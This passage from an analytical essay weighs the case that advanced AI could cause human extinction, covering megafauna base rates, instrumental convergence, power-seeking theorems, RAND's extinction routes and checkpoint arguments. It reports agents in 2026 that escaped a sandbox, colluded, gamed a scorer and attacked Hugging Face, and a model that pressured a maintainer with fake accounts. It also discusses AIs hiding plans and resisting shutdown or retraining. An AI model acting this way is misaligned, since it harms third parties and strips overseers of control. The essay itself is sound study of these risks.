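Long exposure to humans seems to have helped large mammals survive. African animals lived alongside human ancestors for millions of years, so they could adapt while the hunters slowly got better. Svenning and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how the animals adapted. Diseases may also have kept human numbers down in Africa, or early humans may have already killed off the most vulnerable species. Cantalapiedra and colleagues cast doubt on the last explanation, because the variety of giant plant-eaters in Africa began to decline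 about 4 million years ago, before any human ancestor could hunt them.

People have had no such exposure to machines more capable than themselves. In *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, the forum writer kpurens takes some hope from the African case and suggests that people could adapt as AI develops. People can change their laws and habits within a few years instead of waiting for evolution, but AI is changing much faster than stone-age weapons did. The African example is therefore more encouraging if AI improves slowly.

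Remoteness protected some animals for a while. Woolly mammoths survived in northern Siberia for thousands of years after disappearing from most of their range, and thylacines, striped marsupial predators, lasted in Tasmania until Europeans colonized it. A remote village might similarly outlast a disaster that destroyed the world's cities, but it would be much less safe from an AI that had aircraft and satellites and was trying to take the land.

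Other animals survived because they were useful. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, is extinct, but there are more than a billion cattle. People might also be useful to AI, for example as workers, as long as they were cheaper than machines. This kind of survival is not very reassuring, because farmers decide when cattle breed and die, and cattle have almost no control over their own lives. Usefulness can also end, as it did for most working horses once farmers had tractors.

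Humans breed too slowly for reproduction to protect them much from extinction. Like elephants, they usually have one offspring at a time and take well over a decade to grow up.

That leaves deliberate protection. Europe now has more than 160 times as many European bison as in the early 1960s and about 19 times as many wolves. Svenning and colleagues attribute such recoveries to greater human tolerance. The bison did nothing to bring this about, and their survival still depends on people wanting them. A powerful AI would protect people in the same way only if it cared about them or reliably followed instructions to keep them safe. Unlike the bison, people can try to arrange this in advance.

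### The extinctions as a base rate

A base rate is how often something has happened in similar cases. Forecasters often start with one and then adjust it for whatever is special about the case in front of them. The hard part is deciding which cases are similar. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected several sets of cases, or reference classes, for the danger from superhuman AI. One consists of species that met a much more intelligent newcomer, or one with abilities new to their surroundings. Even within this class, the answer depends enormously on the comparison:

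| Comparison | Share extinct |
|---|---|
| Genera of large mammals, after humans arrived | 67% |
| Species of large mammals, after humans arrived | 50% |
| All mammal species, projected over the next 100 years | 16% |
| Species of large mammals, averaged over the eight species of great apes | 6% |
| Island birds, for each mammal predator that people introduced | 0.6% |
| Species of large mammals, averaged over 450 species of primates | 0.1% |
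| Island birds, for each mammal herbivore that people introduced | 0% |

The 6 percent comes from dividing 50 percent by eight, because humans are one of eight species of great apes and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven. Dividing by eight makes sense if we have no idea whether AI would be more like a human or an orangutan, but the AI that people fear would be more capable than an orangutan. The rows at the top fit the view that AI would stand to us as humans stood to mammoths, and the lower rows fit doubts about that view. Much of the spread therefore comes from the earlier dispute about intelligence and control.

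We also have to decide which mammals people resemble. Large mammals suffered heavy losses, but figures from Svenning and colleagues add up to only 221 extinctions among 4,867 mammal species of all sizes, or less than 5 percent. Lister (2011), in *Fifty Thousand Years of Extinction*, notes that the event doesn't compare with the great mass extinctions, which killed 75 to 90 percent of all species, because it affected only large mammals. People are fairly large and breed slowly, like the mammals that died out, but they are also numerous, live almost everywhere and eat almost anything, which is more typical of the survivors. The closest comparison might be with other human species, such as the Neanderthals, who lived in much the same way as our ancestors. All of them are gone, but climate may have contributed, and some interbred with *Homo sapiens*, so it is hard to get an extinction rate from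 them.

The estimate also depends on the method of averaging. Over fifty years, Freitas-Groff's weighted arithmetic mean for this class is 6.7 percent, but the geometric mean, which gives very small numbers more influence, is 0.5 percent. Combining this class with others, including the record of past inventions and known threats such as asteroids, Freitas-Groff estimates a starting probability of extinction from AI by 2070 of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. The equivalent estimates for the share of human resources that AI would control are much higher, at 5 to 60 percent. This difference fits the history of animals, many of which lost their land to people without dying out.

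A range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 is too wide to settle much. It does count against treating extinction as a fantasy, because species have died out after a more capable one arrived, and against treating it as the normal result. The extinct species are not independent trials, because humans were the newcomer each time. If AI differs from humans in some way that matters, counting dozens of extinct species won't make the estimate more reliable.

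### What mammoths could not do

One important difference between AI and human hunters is that AI doesn't eat meat. Freitas-Groff replies that hunting is just one way for a species to expand and use what it finds without regard for its neighbors, and that AI might do this too. This is reasonable, but it assumes AI would want resources people need and would not care what happened to people. Unlike hunters' need for food, an AI's goals depend on how people make it.

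Human hunters already had their appetites when they first met mammoths, and the mammoths had no way to change them. People, by contrast, would be making the AI, and could inspect it and retrain it if they didn't like the results. They have done something similar with wolves, breeding them into dogs, some of which now guard sheep.

This advantage might not last, and it is greatest before developers build a model that can resist retraining. A model might behave well in every test and badly afterward, and if it could also resist retraining, its makers would be in a position more like the mammoths'.

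Mammoths also could not have kept people from evolving in Africa or walking into Siberia. The base rates all describe what happened after a more capable species arrived, and no animal could influence whether one would. Superintelligence will arrive only if people build it, and a halt is conceivable because people can discuss the danger beforehand, make agreements and check whether others are keeping them.

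## Whether a more capable AI would act against people

The third step in the case for a halt is that an AI with enough control would act against human interests. This depends on the AI having a motive that doesn't come from biology. Hunger drove people to take land from other animals, but a machine has no hunger, and no fear of death unless training happens to produce something similar.

The usual answer is that pursuing a goal is enough to bring an AI into conflict with people. Most large projects need energy, materials and uninterrupted time. People own the energy and materials, and they can interrupt the work. An AI with a big enough project could therefore end up competing with people, even if it needed nothing for itself. This answer assumes both that a highly intelligent machine could have a goal that takes no account of people, and that such a goal would give it reason to take what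 people use.

### Any goal, similar means

According to the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named in a 2012 paper, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, explain the name with a graph that has intelligence along one axis and goals along the other. If the thesis is right, a mind could exist at nearly any point on the graph, so a brilliant mind could have counting grains of sand as its only goal. Being good at reaching goals doesn't determine which goals to have, just as a chemist's knowledge is as useful for poisoning people as for curing them.

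The thesis is only about what is possible. The forum essay *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* rightly criticizes people who defend this modest claim and then reason as if they had shown that hostile AI is likely. Bostrom's paper points out that an artificial mind need not care about loyalty or reputation, as members of a social species do, which is a good reason not to assume that a clever AI will be kind. But developers train models to do particular things, and this should make some goals much more likely than others.

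The claim about AI taking what people use rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that most final goals give an agent reason to pursue the same intermediate goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out this idea in 2008, and Bostrom developed it in 2012. Bostrom listed five such intermediate goals: survival, keeping its final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources.

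Suppose someone gives a superintelligent machine the seemingly harmless task of calculating as many digits of π as possible. Because π never ends, the machine could always calculate more digits with more chips, so it has a reason to keep getting chips and the electricity to run them, including electricity that homes and hospitals are already using. It also has a reason to prevent its owners from switching it off and engineers from giving it a different goal, since either would stop the calculation. If it expects people to object to losing their electricity, it would do better to hide its plans until they can't stop it.

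If the goal is only the first million digits, a laptop can calculate them in about a second, and then there is nothing left to gain. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that a machine with a limited goal might still keep using resources to check that it had really finished. This could happen only if the machine gave weight to tiny chances of error and had no instruction to stop. Grace adds that a goal has to reach far into the future to be dangerous. For example, someone who cares most about winning a timed chess game shouldn't spend that time earning money for better chess lessons.

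The dangerous goals are therefore open-ended and long-term. Most errands aren't like that, but companies want AI to pursue some goals that are, such as increasing revenue, which has no natural stopping point.

### An attempt to prove it

Stories like the one about π persuade some people and strike others as science fiction. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) looked for a theorem instead. They used a Markov decision process, a simple mathematical model of an agent in an environment with a finite number of states. The agent's actions move it from one state to another, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

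They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure it, they take many reward functions, work out how well the agent could do on each one from a given state, and average the results:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for already being there, which the agent can't affect. E is the average over reward functions. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

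For example, suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is off stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of a single random number. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers, and each additional state it could settle in would raise its power further.

The main result doesn't depend on the rewards being random. Suppose an agent must end up in one of four states and stay there, either switched off or in one of three rooms. The rewards 10, 5, 2 and 0 can be assigned to these states in 24 orders, and only six of them give "off" the 10. In the other 18, an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward will avoid shutdown. With a thousand rooms, it would avoid shutdown in 1,000 of every 1,001 orders. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that, for any reward function,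 if one group of final outcomes contains a copy of another, at least as many reshufflings of the rewards favor the larger group as the smaller one. In the video game Pac-Man, death leads to a single "game over" state while survival leads to thousands of others, so most reward functions favor staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

This explains how an agent could resist shutdown without a survival instinct. But the proof covers only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, whereas real models make mistakes and observe only part of the world. Turner's later *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends results about power-seeking to nearly optimal policies, which partly accounts for such mistakes.

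"Most reward functions" is also a count that weights every reshuffling equally, whereas developers choose rewards on purpose. A developer who attached a large reward to shutting down on request would get an agent that does so. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, though they think it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. They only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at others' expense. An agent can seek power in their sense, by keeping its options open, without reducing other people's options, and they write that they don't yet formally understand when such power-seeking would disempower anybody else.

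### What random goals would lead to

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examines how much follows if an AI's goals are random. Gallow imagines a superintelligence, Sia, who is perfectly rational and whose goals are completely unknown.

Gallow first distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people get what they want, but most don't try to become billionaires, because trying would take up their lives and probably fail. Similarly, Sia won't necessarily pursue resources just because they would be useful. If her only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to build a fortune would delay her.

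Gallow then proves that when Sia compares any two options, such as seizing a power station and leaving it alone, random desires are as likely to favor one as the other. A power station is useful for many things, but Sia's desires can be about what she does as well as what she ends up with. For example, if she likes calculating π, she may prefer to keep doing that rather than fight a war.

Biases do appear when Sia has more options or makes a series of choices. Suppose that on each of five days she can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. The first prize has a one in five chance of being her favorite, so she has an 80 percent chance of waiting. Gallow therefore agrees with Turner and colleagues that an agent with random goals tends to choose what leaves it more choices. He also finds that such an agent tends to choose options that leave less to chance and,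 in many decisions, to keep its current desires. He finds no general tendency toward survival, resources, technology or self-improvement.

Survival is missing because the option that leads to more choices can also be the more dangerous one. Gallow imagines that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which she gets the same choice again if she survives. Playing leads to more possible choices, so random desires tend to favor it.

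If Gallow is right, catastrophe isn't the default result of a random goal. But nobody will give an AI a random goal. Companies train models to make money, win customers and do research, and money and computing power help with all of those. The goals AI will have may therefore give it more reason to gather resources than a random goal would, but also more reason to treat people well, since developers train for that too. Gallow concludes that we need empirical work on what future systems will want, if they want anything.

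The tendency to keep current desires is the most worrying of the three, because people's main safeguard against a badly behaved AI is to retrain it. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that drops a goal isn't failing to pursue any goal it still has, so it isn't being irrational. This shows that a rational AI could let people change its goals, but the AI might still resist, because while it has the old goal it can foresee that retraining will lead to less of whatever it is pursuing.

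### Would a superintelligence think better of it?

Müller and Cannon ask why a superintelligence couldn't question its own goal, just as a person who grew up counting grains of sand might one day wonder whether it was worth doing. They think the standard argument for AI risk avoids this question by using "intelligence" in two senses, which would make the argument invalid. The claim that a machine could escape human control depends on it having general intelligence, like ours but much greater, while the claim that it could have any goal depends only on instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end.

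They think that using a single meaning of "intelligence" throughout doesn't help. A machine with only instrumental intelligence would be like today's programs for the board game Go, which beat every human player but consider only the board. A machine with general intelligence could think beyond the board and notice that it can't win if someone turns it off. They see no principled reason why it couldn't also notice that some things matter more than winning at Go.

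Müller and Cannon are right that an AI clever enough to take control could think about its goals, but it is much less clear that thinking would change them. When people give up a goal on reflection, it is usually because they find that it conflicts with something else they care about. A machine whose only goal was to win at Go would find no such conflict. Like many murderers, it could understand that people consider murder wrong and still kill. Müller and Cannon consider this reply, that a machine might have moral insight without moral motivation, and respond that its defenders need to argue for it rather than assume it.

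AI could be dangerous whether or not it would improve its values on reflection. It might, but relying on that without evidence would be risky. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that a highly capable AI with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

### How strong the goals are, and how wrong

Grace doubts that useful AI has to pursue its goals so relentlessly. The machine in the π story is a utility maximizer, which scores every possible outcome and always takes the action with the best expected score. No physical system can do all that calculation, so every real agent falls short of this ideal, some by a long way. Grace illustrates the range with thermostats. A simple one turns on the heat, a cleverer one also opens and closes the windows, and the most extreme one buys research and builds a mining empire to keep the room at 68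 degrees.

Buyers might not want strongly goal-directed AI. A household robot could tidy the house reliably by following a huge number of rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north," without ever looking for new ways to tidy it. Grace suggests that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in ways nobody foresaw.

Some researchers expect AI to become more like a maximizer by itself, because an agent with inconsistent preferences wastes effort and so has a reason to fix them. Grace replies that fixing them may not work. An agent with circular preferences among apples, oranges and pears might adjust one preference and end up as inconsistent as before.

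When Grace made this argument in 2022, she wrote that if she was right, demand might be mostly for systems that turn inputs into outputs, like image generators, and AI might rarely do anything shocking. The first part hasn't held up well, since companies now sell agents that work through long tasks by themselves. But an agent can work on a task for days without maximizing anything, so these products don't refute her main point.

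Grace also asks how wrong an AI's goals would have to be to cause a disaster. People's values differ, and few of us would consider it a catastrophe if the future followed a neighbor's values instead of our own. An AI's values could presumably differ from ours by a similar amount without disaster. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued that human value is fragile. If boredom were left out, for example, the best possible future might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace answers that a drawing of a face also goes badly wrong without a nose, but image generators hardly ever leave out noses. Because they learn from examples, they tend to make small errors throughout an image rather than get one feature completely wrong.

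This is a good answer to the worry that we might forget to mention something important. Grace acknowledges that it doesn't help with a model that learns what people want and only pretends to share those goals. Such a model's real goals could be almost anything.

Even badly mismatched goals don't always lead to conflict. AI Impacts points out that people already coordinate with others whose goals are very different from theirs, and sometimes bad. But they do so partly because they would lose a lot by fighting and can gain by cooperating, and both reasons weaken as one side becomes much stronger than the other.

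### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

Events in 2026 provided some of the evidence Gallow had asked for. In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Instead, about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorized message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. OpenAI didn't know at the time that its agents were attacking anyone, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

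OpenAI then let outsiders study what the agents had been trying to do. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI examining records of the agents' actions and the reasoning they wrote down as they worked.

METR concluded that the agents' main motive was to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI had first reported that they broke in to steal solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. But Greenblatt (2026) explains in a summary of the investigation that the agents had found a way to cheat on every exercise within four hours, and they carried on for days afterward. They seem to have believed that the scoring system would reject a correct answer reached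 in the wrong way, and Greenblatt describes long joint efforts to trick the scorer. The agents rarely seemed to be trying to hide from people.

This looks a lot like instrumental convergence. The agents had a small, mundane goal, and to achieve it they sought access and information that belonged to someone else. They also cooperated without being told to, which is evidence against the hope that copies of a model will compete with one another. But they showed little drive to survive. Some risked their own results because the group might benefit, which fits Gallow's account better than Bostrom's list.

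One agent decided that the others were engaged in "malicious activity" and did not take part. Another joined the attack but vetoed a plan to deceive people. Agents with the same training can evidently behave differently, even in similar circumstances.

The findings call for caution. Readers on the forum LessWrong, commenting under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, noted that OpenAI had limited the investigators to seven questions and one week of activity. The investigators also couldn't run new tests on the model behind most of the attack. They relied heavily on another OpenAI model to read the records, and it sometimes understated how bad the agents' conduct was. The exercises may also have encouraged cheating, because they asked for hacking and, by the investigators' estimate, 30 to 40 percent of the target programs were impossible to break into in the intended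 way, so agents could only fail or cheat on them. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often agents misbehave in ordinary work, though people will surely give AI impossible tasks again.

### Whether a model knows that the harm is real

A second incident raises the question of whether a model that attacks someone knows that its target is real. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it runs such tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with internet access and some safety filters off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute says no harm resulted.

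One possible explanation was that the model thought none of it was real. Anthropic had found four other incidents in which Claude reached the open internet during security tests, and in all four the testers had told it that it was in a simulation. A model that believes this may not think it is harming anyone, so its conduct, though still dangerous, is weak evidence that it would knowingly attack people.

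The Hugging Face attack offers some evidence on Müller and Cannon's question of whether a clever machine would reconsider what it is doing. The agent that called the attack malicious decided to avoid it, so it acted on its judgment. The agent that vetoed the deception had already helped with the attack, so it objected to only part of the harm. People are often inconsistent in this way too. A more capable model might be more consistent, but it could become so either by acting on its stated morals or by dropping them.

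### Whether better training carries over

Developers respond to incidents like these with more training, which helps only if the model also behaves better in situations the training didn't cover. If a company trains a model on cases much like those in its safety test, a better score could mean that the model has become less willing to do harm, or only that it has learned to pass the test, and the company couldn't tell which from the score alone.

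Grace expects the gap between an AI's values and people's to shrink as developers train it on more data. But her comparison with faces is less reassuring about unfamiliar situations, because an image generator usually has to produce faces much like those it learned from, while an AI with a lot of power would be in a situation that no training example closely matched.

### From today's agents to far more capable ones

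The 2026 incidents are strong evidence that AI can act against people even if nobody gave it human drives or told it to do harm. OpenAI's agents were only trying to get a good score. They also showed that an AI doesn't have to be a perfect utility maximizer to act this way, since they were inconsistent and fallible, and some of them showed scruples.

But OpenAI's agents had the short-term goal of scoring well on a set of exercises, which doesn't require lasting control over people. An agent that cheats to pass a test may have no use for power once the test is over. The argument for loss of control depends on AI having longer-term goals and more to gain from power, and it is still unknown whether training will produce such goals. Companies have a commercial reason to want AI that works on longer projects, so we can't rely on its goals staying short-term.

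Greater capability could raise or lower the risk that an AI acts against people. A more capable model can solve more problems honestly, so it has less reason to cheat, and it should be better at working out what people meant. But it also has more ways to cheat, and it may be better at recognizing tests and behaving well only during them. Some of the conduct in July came from misunderstanding the scoring system. A more capable model might have avoided that mistake, but it might also have been harder to catch.

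Serious incidents seem to be rare. Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million records that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access, and Claude found no cases as severe as the four Anthropic already knew about. That is reassuring about present models, because people can usually contain what one does. It would be less reassuring about a model powerful enough that a single failure could be permanent. Copies of a model also share its flaws, so many could fail in the same way at once, as hundreds did in July.

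According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst of them to find out what motivated the conduct and how training produced those motives. That would help developers predict what the next model will do. But no test on today's models can directly show how an AI would act if it could actually take control. Developers could observe that only in a model capable of taking control, and if it did, they might not be able to take control back.

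## Whether losing control would end in extinction

People might survive even if an AI took control and its developers could not take it back. The fourth step in the case for a halt is that they would not, but killing everyone is much harder than defeating everyone. An army wins a war once the other side can no longer resist, and most of the losing population usually survives. To cause extinction, an AI would also have to kill those who surrendered, those who fled and those on remote islands who took no part. *Extinction of the human species* notes that an AI could leave a few people alive only if they were unable to feed themselves or have children.

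Sienicki and Sienicki separate the chance that a dangerous process begins from the chance that people live through it. In simplified form:

P(extinction through *F*) = P(*F*) × (1 − *Q*)

Here *F* is some dangerous process involving AI, and *Q* is the chance that people avoid extinction once it has begun. If *F* has a 20 percent chance of happening and *Q* is 95 percent, the chance of extinction by this route is 1 percent. If *Q* is only 50 percent, that chance rises to 10 percent. People who agree on the chance of *F* can therefore give chances of extinction that differ tenfold. *Q* also depends on the period considered, since people are more likely to survive until 2100 than to survive indefinitely.

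### RAND's three routes

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), three researchers at the RAND Corporation, a think tank, examined whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, pathogens or deliberate heating of the climate. They set aside whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it.

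RAND found nuclear war the least likely route to extinction. The nine nuclear powers have just over 12,000 warheads, and people are too numerous and spread out for the explosions to reach them all. The fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. RAND considered several ways AI might start such a war, including being given a part in a government's launch decisions and deceiving the people who make them. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* reports that the researchers found no plausible way for any of these to end in extinction.

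The RAND researchers were less sure about pathogens. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 4,000 survivors, it would have to kill more than 99.99995 percent of people. Even a disease that killed everyone it infected would leave 800,000 survivors if it failed to reach one person in 10,000. The researchers thought a combination of pathogens could probably be made almost completely lethal, so the main obstacle is isolation. Some communities would cut themselves off as soon as they heard the news, and the AI would have to find and kill them separately. The researchers could not say whether pathogens were a likely route to extinction, but could not rule them out.

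The third route was to heat the planet with industrial gases. Ordinary global warming would leave people somewhere to live, even if only near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and a mass of them smaller than annual plastic production could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The researchers called this a true extinction threat that might refute their hypothesis, though they found it unclear what AI would contribute. An AI would have to produce the gases on a huge scale and hide this from international monitoring.

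From these three cases, RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

1. the objective of causing it;
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants;
3. the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing;
4. the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

Vermeer thinks an attempt would fail if any of the four were missing, but that someone could plausibly build an AI with all of them, perhaps by accident.

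The fourth requirement may be the hardest to meet. Data centers need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and people supply all of these. If a pandemic killed the staff of the power stations, the AI's computers could lose power while islanders were still alive. Before attacking, an AI would therefore need machines that could do this work. Another paper from RAND warns that millions of robots could one day be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries." That would quickly give an AI many workers, but a robot that can stack shelves can't necessarily repair a transformer, let alone manufacture chips.

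RAND's conclusions about each route may also be too optimistic, as its researchers partly acknowledged. An attacker could combine methods, so that one killed the people another had missed. Survivors of a collapse would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, and might die out long after the attack.

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Geoffrey Irving (2026), a former chief scientist of AISI, argues that a superintelligent AI could kill everyone with only a few types of capability, and he puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50 percent. RAND and Irving agree that extinction requires particular abilities, but Irving considers that requirement much less of an obstacle. Much of the disagreement depends on whether one imagines AI that is somewhat better than today's or far beyond it.

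Sienicki and Sienicki offer a longer list (capability, autonomy, access to outside systems, persistence and strategic competence) but don't treat every item as a requirement. A person could supply what the AI lacks. Someone who wanted to cause mass death would supply the objective and perhaps the access, so the AI might need only technical skill. This makes catastrophe easier to cause, but it does less to make extinction easier, since the person and any accomplices would have to want to die too or expect to survive.

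### Whether people could step in

The main argument of *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a *Noema* essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers, is that an AI that needs people has a reason to keep them alive. AI depends on people to mine and ship metals, build chip factories and lay cables. A superintelligence would presumably notice this, they argue, and would look after people much as people have reason to look after the plants that produce their oxygen. It could do without people only if the entire supply chain, from the mine to the data center, ran by itself, and they expect robotics to advance too slowly for that to happen in the foreseeable future.

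Richards and colleagues accept that a rogue AI could cause extinction, but they think a series of checkpoints would reveal when the danger was becoming serious. People could stop and reconsider at every major step toward a fully automated economy, and at every decision to give AI control over weapons of mass destruction or to build more data centers.

AI does depend on people, but this offers limited protection because an AI that needs some people doesn't need all of them. If ten million workers and their suppliers could keep its machines running, it would have a selfish reason to preserve only about one person in 800. It would also have a reason to automate those workers' jobs as soon as it could, since relying on people leaves it exposed to strikes and shutdowns.

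Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, put the checkpoints argument into explicit premises so that they could test it:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints.
2. These include building it, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the whole economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and failing to switch it off.
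3. At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.

Therefore, people can prevent the threat by making the right decisions.

Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints after superintelligence are nearly worthless. Such an AI could earn money by trading, win people over, and break into military networks. It could store copies of itself in many places, or become so entangled with power grids and banks that switching it off would do enormous damage. They find the first checkpoint, whether to build it at all, more promising, but it works only if people recognize that they are about to build something dangerous and agree not to. New abilities sometimes surprise developers, and tools for explaining what happens inside a model can produce plausible but wrong explanations. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading AI company joined.

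In arguing against the later checkpoints, they define superintelligence by its cognitive ability and infer too quickly that it could get resources without human help. It might well steal a billion dollars in an afternoon, but turning the money into a chip factory would still take years of work by people or by robots that don't yet exist, and many people would be in a position to notice.

Noticing a checkpoint isn't enough to make people stop there, because most checkpoints will look like good business when taken one at a time. A mining company that replaces its drivers with robots does so to save money, and hardly anyone would see that as a step toward extinction. People can also miss things that ought to be obvious. In July 2026, OpenAI didn't realize that hundreds of its own agents were attacking another company. Swoboda and colleagues quote the psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about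 an all-powerful doomsday computer, "don't build one." That is good advice, but it supports stopping at the first checkpoint and gives no reason to be relaxed about passing it.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems could not cause people to lose control of AI, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). AI would first have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Capabilities are improving so fast that this finding could be out of date within months.

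### What an AI in control could do

The obstacles RAND identifies mostly apply to an AI that attacks while people still run the world. In *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, argues that an AI would take control first, and that whoever is in control can then bring about extinction by any means and over any length of time. Conquerors rarely kill everyone to gain control. The Netherlands, with a population of about 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, which the Observatory puts at about 0.01 percent of the population.

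The bombing came on top of a military defeat, so 0.01 percent understates what it took to force the surrender. In the years that followed, the German authorities deported and murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews, which they could not have done before they controlled it. Many of the survivors stayed hidden until Germany lost the war, but people hiding from an AI with permanent control could not wait for its defeat.

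Control would remove most of the items on RAND's list. An AI that already ran the factories wouldn't need to deceive anybody, and could take a century to build machines that maintained its power supply. But it would also have less reason to kill people. The Observatory explains how an AI in control could cause extinction "if desired," but not why it would want to. One motive for killing people is to stop them from switching the AI off or building a rival. An AI that had securely disempowered everyone would already have achieved that, and would have little reason to spend much effort exterminating people who couldn't threaten it.

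The remaining danger is that AIs could be indifferent to us. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if powerful AIs don't care about us and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect." RAND's first requirement, an objective of causing extinction, doesn't apply here, just as hunters had no such objective when they helped to wipe out the mammoths. Richards and colleagues use the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, to show that causing extinction doesn't require superior intelligence either. The spread of plants in that period changed the atmosphere and probably helped to kill off three-quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants. The example also shows that a species can die from changes that nobody aimed at it.

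Waste heat is one way this could happen. People use energy at a rate of roughly 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If a machine economy running on nuclear power started at today's level and doubled its energy use every five years, after about 46 years it would release a tenth as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the sun. That would warm the planet several times as strongly as all the greenhouse gases people have added so far. An AI that didn't need crops or a cool climate might let this happen.

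At that point, though, all the energy people use today would equal one six-hundredth of the AI's. Keeping some people alive in cooled or sheltered places would take a very small share of its resources, so even a slight concern for human life could give it enough reason to do so. Extinction as a side effect therefore requires an AI whose concern for people is almost exactly zero. Grace's comparison with image generators gives some reason to expect training to instill at least a little concern, unless the model is only pretending to share its developers' goals. But an AI with only slight concern might keep people alive in conditions they would hate.

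People who survived the initial loss of control could also go extinct later. Suppose they faced a one in 1,000 chance of extinction each year, because the AI's plans might change or two AIs might fight. The chance of surviving *t* years would be 0.999^*t*, which falls to one half after about 700 years. People might last indefinitely if the yearly risk shrank as things settled down, but they would have no control over whether it did.

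### Losing influence without a takeover

All these scenarios begin with an AI seizing control. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls the risk of such an abrupt, dire event "decisive" and contrasts it with "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller harms build up until society can no longer cope. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarizes the harms in her "perfect storm" scenario as manipulation, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance and loss of trust, economic instability, and violations of rights. For example, people might learn to ignore official warnings after seeing convincing fakes, while mass layoffs cut tax revenue and hacking cripples hospitals. A country in that state could collapse in an epidemic it would once have survived.

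Accumulative risk is a problem for the checkpoints argument because no single harm is an obvious point to stop. But its usual endpoint is a collapse, which would leave survivors and shut down many of the data centers that AI runs on.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow route on which nothing has to collapse. It gives two reasons why economies and governments mostly give people what they want. One is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The less obvious reason is that these systems need people. Labor receives about 60 percent of US national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. For example, thousands of strangers find it worthwhile to grow, ship and brew your coffee because you have earned money to pay for it.

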